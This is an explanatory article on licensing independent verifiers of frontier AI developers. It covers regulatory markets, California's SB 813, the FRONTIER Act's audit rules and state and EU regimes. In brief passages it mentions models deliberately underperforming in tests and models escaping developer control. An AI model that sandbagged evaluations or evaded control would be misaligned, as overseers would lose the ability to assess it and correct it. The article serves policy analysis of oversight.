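# Independent verification organisations for frontier AI: licensing, conflicts of interest and the assignment of auditors

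## What independent verification organisations are and where the idea came from

An independent verification organisation (IVO, or "verifier" for short) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI developers or their systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an IVO as an expert-led body that impartially assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. The first American laws to create or pilot the role date from 2026.

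Such checks would mainly apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes any system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, while laws use thresholds of computing power, revenue or spending.

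### What outsiders can and cannot check

Frontier developers already publish a fair amount about their own safety. They often release a new model with a "system card", which describes the model's behaviour and risks. They also publish safety frameworks, their written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now require this, as a member of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, points out in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

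If a system card reports that a model gives no real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, readers have little way of telling how good the evidence is. Brundage and colleagues write that public information usually leaves out the exact test conditions, whether the result carries over to other settings, and whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

Outsiders can learn only so much by testing the public product. A developer may use its most dangerous systems only in-house, and a capable model might deliberately underperform in a test. Some of the secrecy is also justified, since details of how a model could assist a biological attack could themselves assist one. A law requiring more disclosure would therefore give outsiders only some of the information they lack, which is the basic case for giving independent verifiers access inside the company.

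AI developers already give outside testers access, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, the companies largely control what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read.

### The vocabulary, by way of company accounts

An audit is an outside check of a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using information that the public does not have. If a company's annual accounts report ten million pounds' worth of stock, for example, an auditor can go into the warehouse and count it, which an investor cannot do. The auditor also reads contracts, questions staff and checks whether the company followed its own procedures. In an AI audit, the equivalent of the stock count is an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves, but the audit covers much more than the test results.

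A financial auditor needs a licence from the state to sign off a company's accounts, and the state can withdraw it. Accreditation is a similar recognition of an auditor's competence by a professional or standards body. Certification is a verifier's finding that a developer or system meets a standard, and it corresponds to the auditor's signed opinion that the accounts give a fair picture.

Auditors also classify audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines it, and in a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does.

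### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private bodies to oversee AI dates to December 2019, when Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". They adapted a model from Hadfield's 2017 book on law in the global economy. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) began with the gap in speed and funding between government and industry. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in its 2017 fiscal year, compared with about $6 billion for the entire US National Science Foundation. Clark and Hadfield argued that governments would not develop the tools for overseeing AI on such budgets, and that companies would have a conflict of interest if they oversaw themselves.

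Their remedy was a market for regulation. Governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which would compete for the business. Unlike in self-regulation, the government would decide what the oversight must achieve.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), a later version that was published in a law journal in 2026, restated the problem as two deficits. The "technical deficit" is that legislators and agencies struggle to turn a goal such as "safe" into requirements an engineer can apply. The "democratic deficit" appears when they hand that job to industry standards bodies, because many of the choices are about values. The paper's example is a 2021 report from the International Organization for Standardization that offers statistical measures of bias in AI. Elsewhere in the economy, regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination,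 and they answer to the public in a way that a standards committee does not.

In a regulatory market, the government sets required outcomes, either as a number (such as an accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle. To get and keep a licence, private regulators must show that their methods achieve those outcomes. Companies choose among the licensed regulators and can switch. They are supposed to compare only cost and efficiency, because the licence already sets how well each regulator must protect the public.

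Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to build a biological weapon. In their example, the government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group at the licensing agency judges applicants against a general principle: their work must justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot get the model to help non-state actors produce certain toxins. The companies devise the attacks, while the expert group decides what "high confidence" means and adds more specific requirements or numbers as evidence comes in.

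### An oversight board for auditors

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist, started instead from the harm that algorithms were already doing in hiring, policing and credit. Journalists, academics and civil society groups had found much of it, often without the companies' cooperation and sometimes under legal threat. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reports that Raji wanted a national system for reporting incidents, a right for certified auditors to access company data, and an independent board to certify auditors, set their standards and oversee their work.

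*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) bases its case for such a board on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States set up to oversee financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It also compares 13 existing audit schemes, for subjects ranging from children's toys to nursing homes. Ten were third-party schemes, and in six of those the audited party chose and paid the auditor. All six required accreditation, but only two made auditors rotate. In the other four, a regulator chose the auditor and public officials carried out the inspections.

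The comparison shows that an audit can be called "third-party" without being independent. If the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the result may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company checking itself, as Raji and colleagues put it. Hadfield and Clark had focused mostly on designing a market, while Raji and colleagues focus on the auditors and who disciplines them.

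### Private governance and the first SB 813

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom, names Hadfield and Clark's work as one of the largest inspirations for *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). He changes their scheme by making participation voluntary and offering a reward for it. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own standards and conduct yearly audits of the developers it certifies. A certified developer would get a "safe harbour" from tort liability, so it would not have to compensate people harmed when users misuse its models. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

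Developers might all choose the most lenient body, so Ball proposes a collective penalty. If a lax body's client causes a major harm, the commission can revoke that body's licence, and every developer it certified loses protection at once. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. A commission might also be slow to use it, since it would strip careful developers of their protection along with careless ones.

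Ball's proposal also gives the government a smaller role than Hadfield and Clark's, in which public authorities define the outcomes from the start. His commission would mainly assess whether applicants are technically capable and independent, and would have no broad power to make rules. Lawmakers might add measurable targets later, once there were data on real harms.

A very similar design reached a legislature at almost the same time. Fathom had turned Ball's idea into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, and it sponsored a Californian bill, SB 813. In March 2025, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025) replaced the bill's original text, on how long occupational therapists keep their records, with a proposal for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs. The state attorney general would designate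 MROs for three years at a time, based on a plan that each applicant wrote. The plan had to cover risks including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "malign persuasion", and models that act autonomously or escape the developer's control.

Certification offered developers a large reward. A developer sued over injury or property damage could defend itself by showing that an MRO had certified the system at the time, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

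The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing on AI, identified several problems with the bill. It required the attorney general to consider an applicant's independence from the AI industry but set no threshold for it. MROs would audit their own independence, and the attorney general could not modify an applicant's plan. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become an MRO itself and thought that only a handful of organisations would qualify. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree, both opposed the bill.

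The committee still passed it 10–0, with amendments. The next version required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules and reduced the defence to a "rebuttable presumption", under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise (California Legislature, *SB 813*, 2025). The bill stalled in May 2025 and came back in 2026 with the MROs renamed independent verification organizations. Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted that September, in a form that does not require developers to use one.

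### Who does what, and whether it is a good idea

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes the current version of the proposal. A government authority sets outcomes for safety or risk, with feedback from the public. Licensed IVOs develop technical criteria for judging whether a company has done enough to meet those outcomes, and test the systems that companies volunteer. A company that passes earns a seal of approval and perhaps some legal protection.

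The IVO both writes the technical criteria and tests against them, so Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* is only partly right to describe the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities. The more specific the outcomes the government sets, the more of the standard comes from the government. A maximum number of accidents per million miles leaves a verifier little discretion, while "acceptable mitigation of risk", the phrase in the first version of SB 813, leaves nearly all the decisions to the verifier.

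Supporters argue that private bodies can hire people who understand frontier models and can revise a test without waiting for a legislature. They also expect competition among these bodies to lead to better and cheaper methods.

The argument from expertise seems sound, if limited. The argument from speed is less clear, because a determined government can also move fast. Hadfield and Clark themselves point to China, whose standards body soon turned the 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests. One test requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse. Nobody yet knows how those tests affect quality or cost.

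Competition looks like the weakest of the three for frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with only two or three companies to regulate could hardly support several competing regulators. Few companies build frontier models, and there are also few organisations fit to check them if Fathom's estimate is right.

The first objection to the arrangement is that it lets private bodies make public decisions. How much risk of catastrophe to accept, and in exchange for what benefits, is a public decision rather than a technical one. Hadfield and Clark reply that elected governments keep that decision when they set the outcomes. Their bioweapons example largely supports this, since experts at a public agency decide what counts as "high confidence". The reply is much weaker for the first version of SB 813. Under that bill, a private certificate could have defeated the legal claim of an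 injured person who had no say in the standard, and the attorney general could not have rewritten the plan behind the certificate.

### The four choices

The proposals above differ on four things that every proposal for verifying AI developers must specify: who may audit, what they audit, who selects and pays the auditors, and who checks the auditors' work.

Nearly everyone wants auditors to need some form of public or professional approval, but proposals differ in how hard it would be to get. The first version of SB 813 left the attorney general to judge applicants on their staff, plan and independence. Brundage and colleagues propose graded accreditation, with endorsements for particular specialities.

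Ball prefers that verifiers examine the company as a whole, because developers update their models almost weekly and "the model" may stop being a useful unit. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole organisation, including systems it uses only internally. Kalkar and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that a finding should apply to a defined service, in a particular version and use, and never to a developer or model family in general. They disagree partly because they are worried about different risks. A verifier has to examine the company to assess the risk of a stolen model or a reckless release, but has to examine a hiring tool in use to assess whether it is unfair.

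Hadfield and Clark propose that the developer choose its regulator and pay the fees. Raji and colleagues would prefer that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay, because an auditor who depends on the audited company for business has a reason to please it.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with power to revoke accreditation and with standards that need government approval. Hadfield and Clark rely on the licensing government to measure results, and they give two examples of the harm that can follow when governments neglect oversight. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed years of underfunded supervision by the US aviation regulator. Results are harder to measure for catastrophic AI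 risk. A government can count the crashes of self-driving cars and compare one private regulator's clients with another's, but a verifier that misses a route to a biological weapon may have a clean record until someone uses that route. Whoever oversees frontier verifiers will therefore have to inspect their work directly.

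## How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and run an audit

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers all four of these choices in enough detail to show how a licensing system might run from day to day. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the 74-page bill on 23 July 2026. The biggest AI developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to their unpublished material. The government could withdraw the licence if the verifier did its job badly.

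### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law, and the July text is unlikely to. LegiScan's page on the bill, *US HB9925*, lists it as referred to two House committees and pending in one of them, Energy and Commerce. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. Following an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also hoped to add rules on containing models. OpenAI endorsed the independent audits that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

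Congress was moving slowly on AI in general. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee said in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on New York Times reporting. The House had not voted on the bill by late November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats are due to take control of both chambers. The sponsors have already released a revised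 outline, but the July text is much more detailed.

The FRONTIER Act reworks one part of a larger discussion draft into a bill, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains. Obernolte and Trahan released that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June. It ran to 269 pages and also dealt with fraud and AI literacy, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving it, in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

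The licensing system changed a good deal between the draft and the FRONTIER Act. In the draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, would have licensed the verifiers. One verifier would have checked both whether a developer obeyed the law and whether its safety framework was adequate, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This would have applied to every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act separates the two checks and limits the check on adequacy to much bigger companies. It also makes a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, responsible for licensing. States could not impose new audit obligations on AI developers, and this ban has no end date.

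### Getting a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this rulemaking power as "narrow", but the Under Secretary would have to settle several important questions the bill leaves open, including what counts as a conflict of interest.

An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan setting out the benchmarks and other methods it would use to judge a developer, how it would prescribe and check corrections, and how it would keep its methods up to date as models change. The plan also names any subcontractors and gives the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work. For biological weapons, a plan might propose that biologists try to get dangerous instructions out of a model while engineers check whether the developer's monitoring detects the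 attempts.

Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. They must also find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models it covers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Nobody could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because a verifier can recommend changes to a model but cannot ensure that the developer makes them. The Under Secretary would presumably apply a weaker test, such as whether the methods are likely to catch inadequate safeguards. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on who should get or lose a licence.

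The bill does not define independence from the industry. The licensing rules must require verifiers to report their sources of funding and revenue and to audit the independence of their own staff and leadership. The first version of California's SB 813 also relied on self-auditing, but the FRONTIER Act is stricter because the federal official must be satisfied that an applicant is independent.

A licensed verifier may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. This could matter a lot, since few organisations are likely to employ experts in biology, cybersecurity and corporate governance all at once. The subcontractor must meet the same rules on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and qualifications, and the verifier remains responsible for the whole report.

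In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because this gives the flexibility that supporters of earlier proposals wanted. But licensing depends heavily on one official's ability to tell a good plan from a bad one, and the applicants may well know more about the field than the licensing office does.

### Losing a licence

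The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier has strayed from its plan badly enough to impair its work.
- A material change, such as a new investor, has compromised its independence.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed in its duties under the bill, for example by not reporting when it should.
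- Models that it verified do not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, or did not in the past.

A verifier has a specific defence only when a model it audits fails. It must prove that it identified the problem in a report and recommended corrections that would have been adequate. It must also prove that the model failed because the developer did not make those corrections, and not because of any fault in the verifier's own work.

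Suppose a verifier reports that users can easily get round a model's safeguards against questions about pathogens and recommends a fix, but the developer does nothing. The verifier keeps its licence even if the Under Secretary later finds the safeguards inadequate. A second verifier that tested a similar model carefully but missed the same weakness would lose its licence after such a finding, because the bill makes no exception for reasonable mistakes.

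This harsh rule should make verifiers reluctant to pass a weak developer just to keep it as a client. It might also lead them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness and recommending a correction for each, which would make their reports less useful to a government trying to work out which problems are serious.

The rule lets the Under Secretary act on inadequate safeguards before anyone gets hurt, which is important for risks where the first accident may be a catastrophe. But somebody has to notice the inadequacy, and the bill does not provide for routine inspections of verifiers. The Under Secretary can ask for any verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials, which the verifier must keep for at least five years, and can order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This assessment could serve as a back-check, meaning a second, independent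 inspection that tests the auditor as well as the company. The bill seems to allow a different verifier to do it but does not require one, or specify who would choose and pay the verifier.

The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were few verifiers, for example only three to cover ten companies. The bill contains no procedure for a developer whose verifier loses its licence, and no rule on whether that verifier's earlier findings still count. Licences also have no expiry date, so a verifier would not have to justify its licence again every few years, as it would have under SB 813's original three-year terms.

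### Two audits for two sizes of company

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer has trained or begun training such a model and, over the previous 36 months, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

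Every large developer must write and publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor once a year to check that it did. This compliance auditor does not need a licence but must show competence, including experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

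Very large developers must do all of this and also retain a licensed verifier, which continually assesses whether the framework and the company's actual precautions are adequate. The assessment covers models the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test whether each new model helps people make biological weapons, and allows release only if novices using the model do no better than novices with a search engine. The compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the test and followed the release rule, so a company with a poor framework could pass every year by following it. The licensed verifier asks whether novices are the right people to test, since a trained biologist with bad intentions might get much more help from the model.

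The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so even a company that faces only the compliance audit could not write whatever it liked. Still, the size thresholds leave gaps. A very large developer has to meet both figures, so a company that had raised and spent $20 billion but had almost no sales would not face an adequacy assessment. The Under Secretary may also raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training methods get more efficient, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations may eventually be as dangerous as today's frontier models, and bringing it under the bill would take a new act of Congress.

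Both kinds of auditor can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, but on different terms. The developer may forbid a compliance auditor to take notes or copy documents, and may require it to read them on the premises. Security rules for a licensed verifier must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the verifier must describe in its report any material limit on what it could see.

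### One assessment, with dates

The first audit report might not arrive until more than two years after enactment. If a version of the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August 2027. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first verifier with capacity to take clients on 1 December 2027, existing very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to retain one. Verifiers must report at least every six months, so the first report might not arrive until 1 June 2029. If no applicant qualified for a licence, the duty to retain a verifier would never start.

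From that first report, the deadlines are short:

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2029 | The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. |
| 15 June | The developer must have told the verifier, in writing, what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections (14 days). |
| 22 June | The verifier must have given the developer a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate (7 more days). |
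| 1 July | The developer must have filed its own report with the Under Secretary, including the verifier's opinion, and published a summary and redacted copy of the assessment (30 days from the start). |
| 1 December | The verifier's next regular report is due at the latest. |

The dates after 15 June assume that each side uses all the time it is allowed. The verifier can report more often than every six months if it thinks the risks justify it.

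The report has to cover the methods and materials the verifier used, any limits on its work, its assessment of the developer's precautions, the weaknesses it found, and the corrections it recommends. A senior person at the verifier must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

Sending the report to both parties at once makes it harder for a developer to get bad findings removed before the government sees them. A compliance auditor's report, by contrast, goes to the developer first. But the protection is incomplete, because the bill does not prohibit a verifier from showing the developer a draft. The verifier's later opinion on the developer's promised corrections goes only to the developer, which passes it on to the Under Secretary as part of a summary. The developer could be fined for misrepresenting anything material in that filing.

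The published copy may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, among other things. The developer must describe and justify what it has removed. If federal or state officials think it has removed too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the matter.

### When something changes between reports

AI can change a lot in six months, so the bill also requires supplemental reports. The verifier must send one within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that the corrections it recommended would no longer be enough, or that the developer's account of its own actions was misleading or has become inaccurate.

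Suppose the June assessment was favourable, but on 10 September the verifier decides that a newly discovered capability has made the safeguards inadequate. The verifier must report by 17 September. The developer then has until 24 September to reply to the verifier, the verifier has until 1 October to give its opinion, and the developer must send both documents to the Under Secretary by 8 October.

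The public might hear nothing about this for months. Developers must publish the regular reports but not the supplemental ones, and material that the Under Secretary receives is exempt from freedom of information requests. Someone who read the favourable summary in July could keep relying on it until the developer published the December report, possibly as late as 31 December. State attorneys general who sign up would receive the supplemental report, but customers and investors would have no right to see it.

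If a verifier determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with the possibility of renewal. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who does so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

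The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is years away, so a verifier might have to refer most of its seriously adverse findings to the Secretary. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

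Outside such emergencies, the government has much less power. It can fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for each violation if the developer fails to retain a verifier, denies it access, or misses a filing. A developer could therefore be fined about $365 million for a single violation that lasts a year. That is roughly a fifth of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, but less than 1 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year.

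A developer would face no fine if it replied to the recommended corrections on time but did not make them. It would have to publish the unfavourable assessment, with redactions, and the Under Secretary could order another one. A developer also would not need a favourable assessment before releasing a model. According to Faisal, the sponsors' revised outline would allow the government to issue corrective orders when a company leaves serious risks unaddressed. This would close what looks like the largest gap in the enforcement provisions.

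The Act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Developers can be fined for violating any of a list of subsections, but the list includes the one that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which no developer could violate. It omits the duty to give federal officials the unredacted report and supporting materials on request, although the Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to hand them over.

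### The developer picks its own verifier

Under the bill, a very large developer "shall retain" a licensed verifier. The developer can choose any licensed verifier willing to take the job, and would presumably pay the verifier's fees. The bill does not assign verifiers by lottery, require developers to rotate them, or limit how long a verifier may serve the same company. A developer can also dismiss a verifier without giving anyone a reason.

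Strangely, the bill bans financial interests and fees that depend on the result only for the compliance auditor, whose job is more mechanical. Licensed verifiers have to make much more debatable judgements, but the bill leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. Those rules would probably include similar bans, but a future Under Secretary could weaken them. A licensed firm could also do both audits, and would then risk losing two fees instead of one.

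The bill requires verifiers to be fully independent of the AI industry, which seems hard to achieve when a handful of AI companies supply their income. The Under Secretary might interpret the requirement as ruling out shareholdings, shared directors and staff with recent industry jobs, but accept fees as unavoidable. The sponsors seem to have recognised the problem, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are and how to make them more independent. The office would also count the licensed verifiers and assess whether they could meet demand.

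Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires verifiers and developers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials, but this is weaker than requiring a running record of the developer's decisions, which a later auditor could compare with the company's account.

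Fathom, which supports the bill, points out that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work does not hold up. The threat of revocation is a stronger deterrent than the conflict-of-interest rules in most of the proposals discussed so far. But a verifier might lose a client at the end of the contract for being too strict, whereas it would lose its licence for being too lenient only if the Under Secretary discovered the problem, perhaps years later. How verifiers respond would depend largely on how often the Under Secretary checked their work.

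Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may make any rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system, and might use that power to require developers to rotate verifiers. Assigning verifiers by lottery would be harder to reconcile with the Act, because its text has the developer retain the verifier. A developer that disliked its assigned verifier would have a good argument in court.

### What counts as acceptable risk

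Everything a verifier does under the bill is based on the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that the sponsors also defined the term in their June draft.

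This definition makes some sense, because almost any capable model carries some risk of catastrophe, and a standard of zero risk would rule out models that might do a great deal of good. But it has odd consequences. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. A safeguard costing $100 million would cut the chance of disaster to 0.1 per cent. This would reduce the expected damage by $9 billion, ninety times the safeguard's cost, but on a literal reading the developer would not have to adopt it, because the model had already passed.

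A company may also impose more risk if it can plausibly forecast greater benefits. The bill does not require that the people who bear the risk share in the benefits, and it does not specify whether the developer's profits count as benefits. It also gives verifiers no method for weighing lives lost against economic gains. The organisations best qualified to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen may not be skilled at forecasting the model's effects on medical research or economic growth, and would probably have to start from the developer's estimates.

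Fathom argues that the bill sets one public standard and holds both developers and verifiers to it. Congress would choose the wording, which is more public control than the first version of SB 813 offered. But two honest verifiers could agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it passes, because one expects larger benefits. The Under Secretary could narrow the disagreement by setting common assumptions, or a maximum probability for certain disasters, in the minimum requirements for assessments. Without such rules, developers would have a reason to hire the verifier that is most optimistic about the benefits of AI.

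### Immunity from lawsuits

A licensed verifier would be immune, under both federal and state law, from all claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed becomes reality. The immunity would apply as long as the verifier held a licence at the time of the assessment, even if the government later revoked it. The developer would get no such protection. The original SB 813, by contrast, would have helped to protect a certified developer from victims' claims.

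The one exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other countermeasures during public health emergencies. The person suing must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that the misconduct occurred and caused the harm. They also cannot demand documents from the verifier until the court has had a chance to dismiss the case, so they must describe deliberate wrongdoing without having seen the verifier's records. If the verifier followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules and guidance, the court must find that there was no wilful misconduct.

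The exception does not cover property or financial losses. The bill counts a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe, but if nobody died or was seriously injured, the victims could not sue the verifier, even if it had knowingly approved worthless safeguards.

Some protection from lawsuits may be necessary to get anyone to apply for a licence, since a single claim after a catastrophe could be many times larger than a verifier's lifetime income. But the bill's protection also covers carelessness, and few other penalties take the place of lawsuits. The fines in the section on verification apply only to developers. A verifier that knowingly misled the government would break the bill's ban on misrepresentation and might be prosecuted under general laws against false statements, but one that was merely careless would mainly risk losing its licence.

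## State and European rules on AI auditors

While the FRONTIER Act is on hold until a new Congress, several states and the European Union already have rules on outside checks of AI developers. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year but does not license the auditors. California and Connecticut approve verifiers but do not require anyone to hire one. None of these regimes yet combines compulsory audits with licensed auditors, as the federal bill would.

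The table compares the measures that differ most from one another. AB 1 is a California bill from December 2026. Its column is based on the summary from its author's office, which omits several of the points compared.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a check compulsory? | Yes, every year, for large developers | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes for companies that sign the code, with exceptions |
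| Who approves the auditor? | No licence | A state agency | The state | No licence; the developer judges who qualifies |
| Who selects? | The developer | The developer | The state | The developer |
| Who pays? | Presumably the developer | The developer may, at market rates | Not in the summary | Presumably the developer |
| Conflict rules | Auditor must disclose conflicts | Fee may not depend on the result; auditor must be free of the client's control | Not in the summary | Evaluator must be independent and external |
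| Who sees the findings? | State officials; the public gets a summary | No rule | Not in the summary | The EU's AI Office |
| Legal effect | Shows officials whether the developer obeyed the law | Relevant in a lawsuit but not conclusive | Sits alongside state power to issue emergency orders | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Timing | Enacted in 2026 | Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules | Introduced on 7 December 2026 | Published in July 2025 |

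### Illinois: compulsory audits by unlicensed auditors

SB 315 applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year. Each year they must also hire a third party to audit their compliance with the law. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, describe the methods and information used, and name everyone who worked on the audit. The lead auditor must sign the report. California's Assembly privacy committee described these terms in July 2026, when it was considering SB 813.

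The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can see the report, while the developer publishes only a high-level summary.

Like the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audit mostly checks whether a company kept its own promises. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to run them and given them real authority. If a framework lets the head of safety delay a release but the chief executive has overruled every delay so far, the auditor should report that, not just confirm that the post exists.

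Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a detailed rulebook, and AI has nothing comparable. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, California's bill to register auditors. They complained that the ecosystem lacked resources, standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. The first auditors in Illinois will therefore have wide freedom to decide what a proper audit involves, and developers will be able to choose among auditors who decide differently.

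The reporting rules address conflicts of interest by requiring the auditor to disclose its procedures for managing them and any conflicts its staff have. This helps an attorney general who reads the full report, but customers who read a high-level summary may never learn whether the lead auditor used to work for the developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may want outside checks, but the audit also requires little of a company that already publishes and follows a framework.

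New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It does not require audits, so the state has to rely mostly on what the companies tell it.

An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, but the legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. According to the Assembly committee, audit clauses were also removed from bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care. By July 2026, no California bill requiring an independent AI audit had become law. The committee explained that legislators and industry had little guidance on who could be an auditor, what standards to apply and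 how to keep auditors independent. SB 813 was meant to provide some of that guidance.

### How SB 813 changed before it passed

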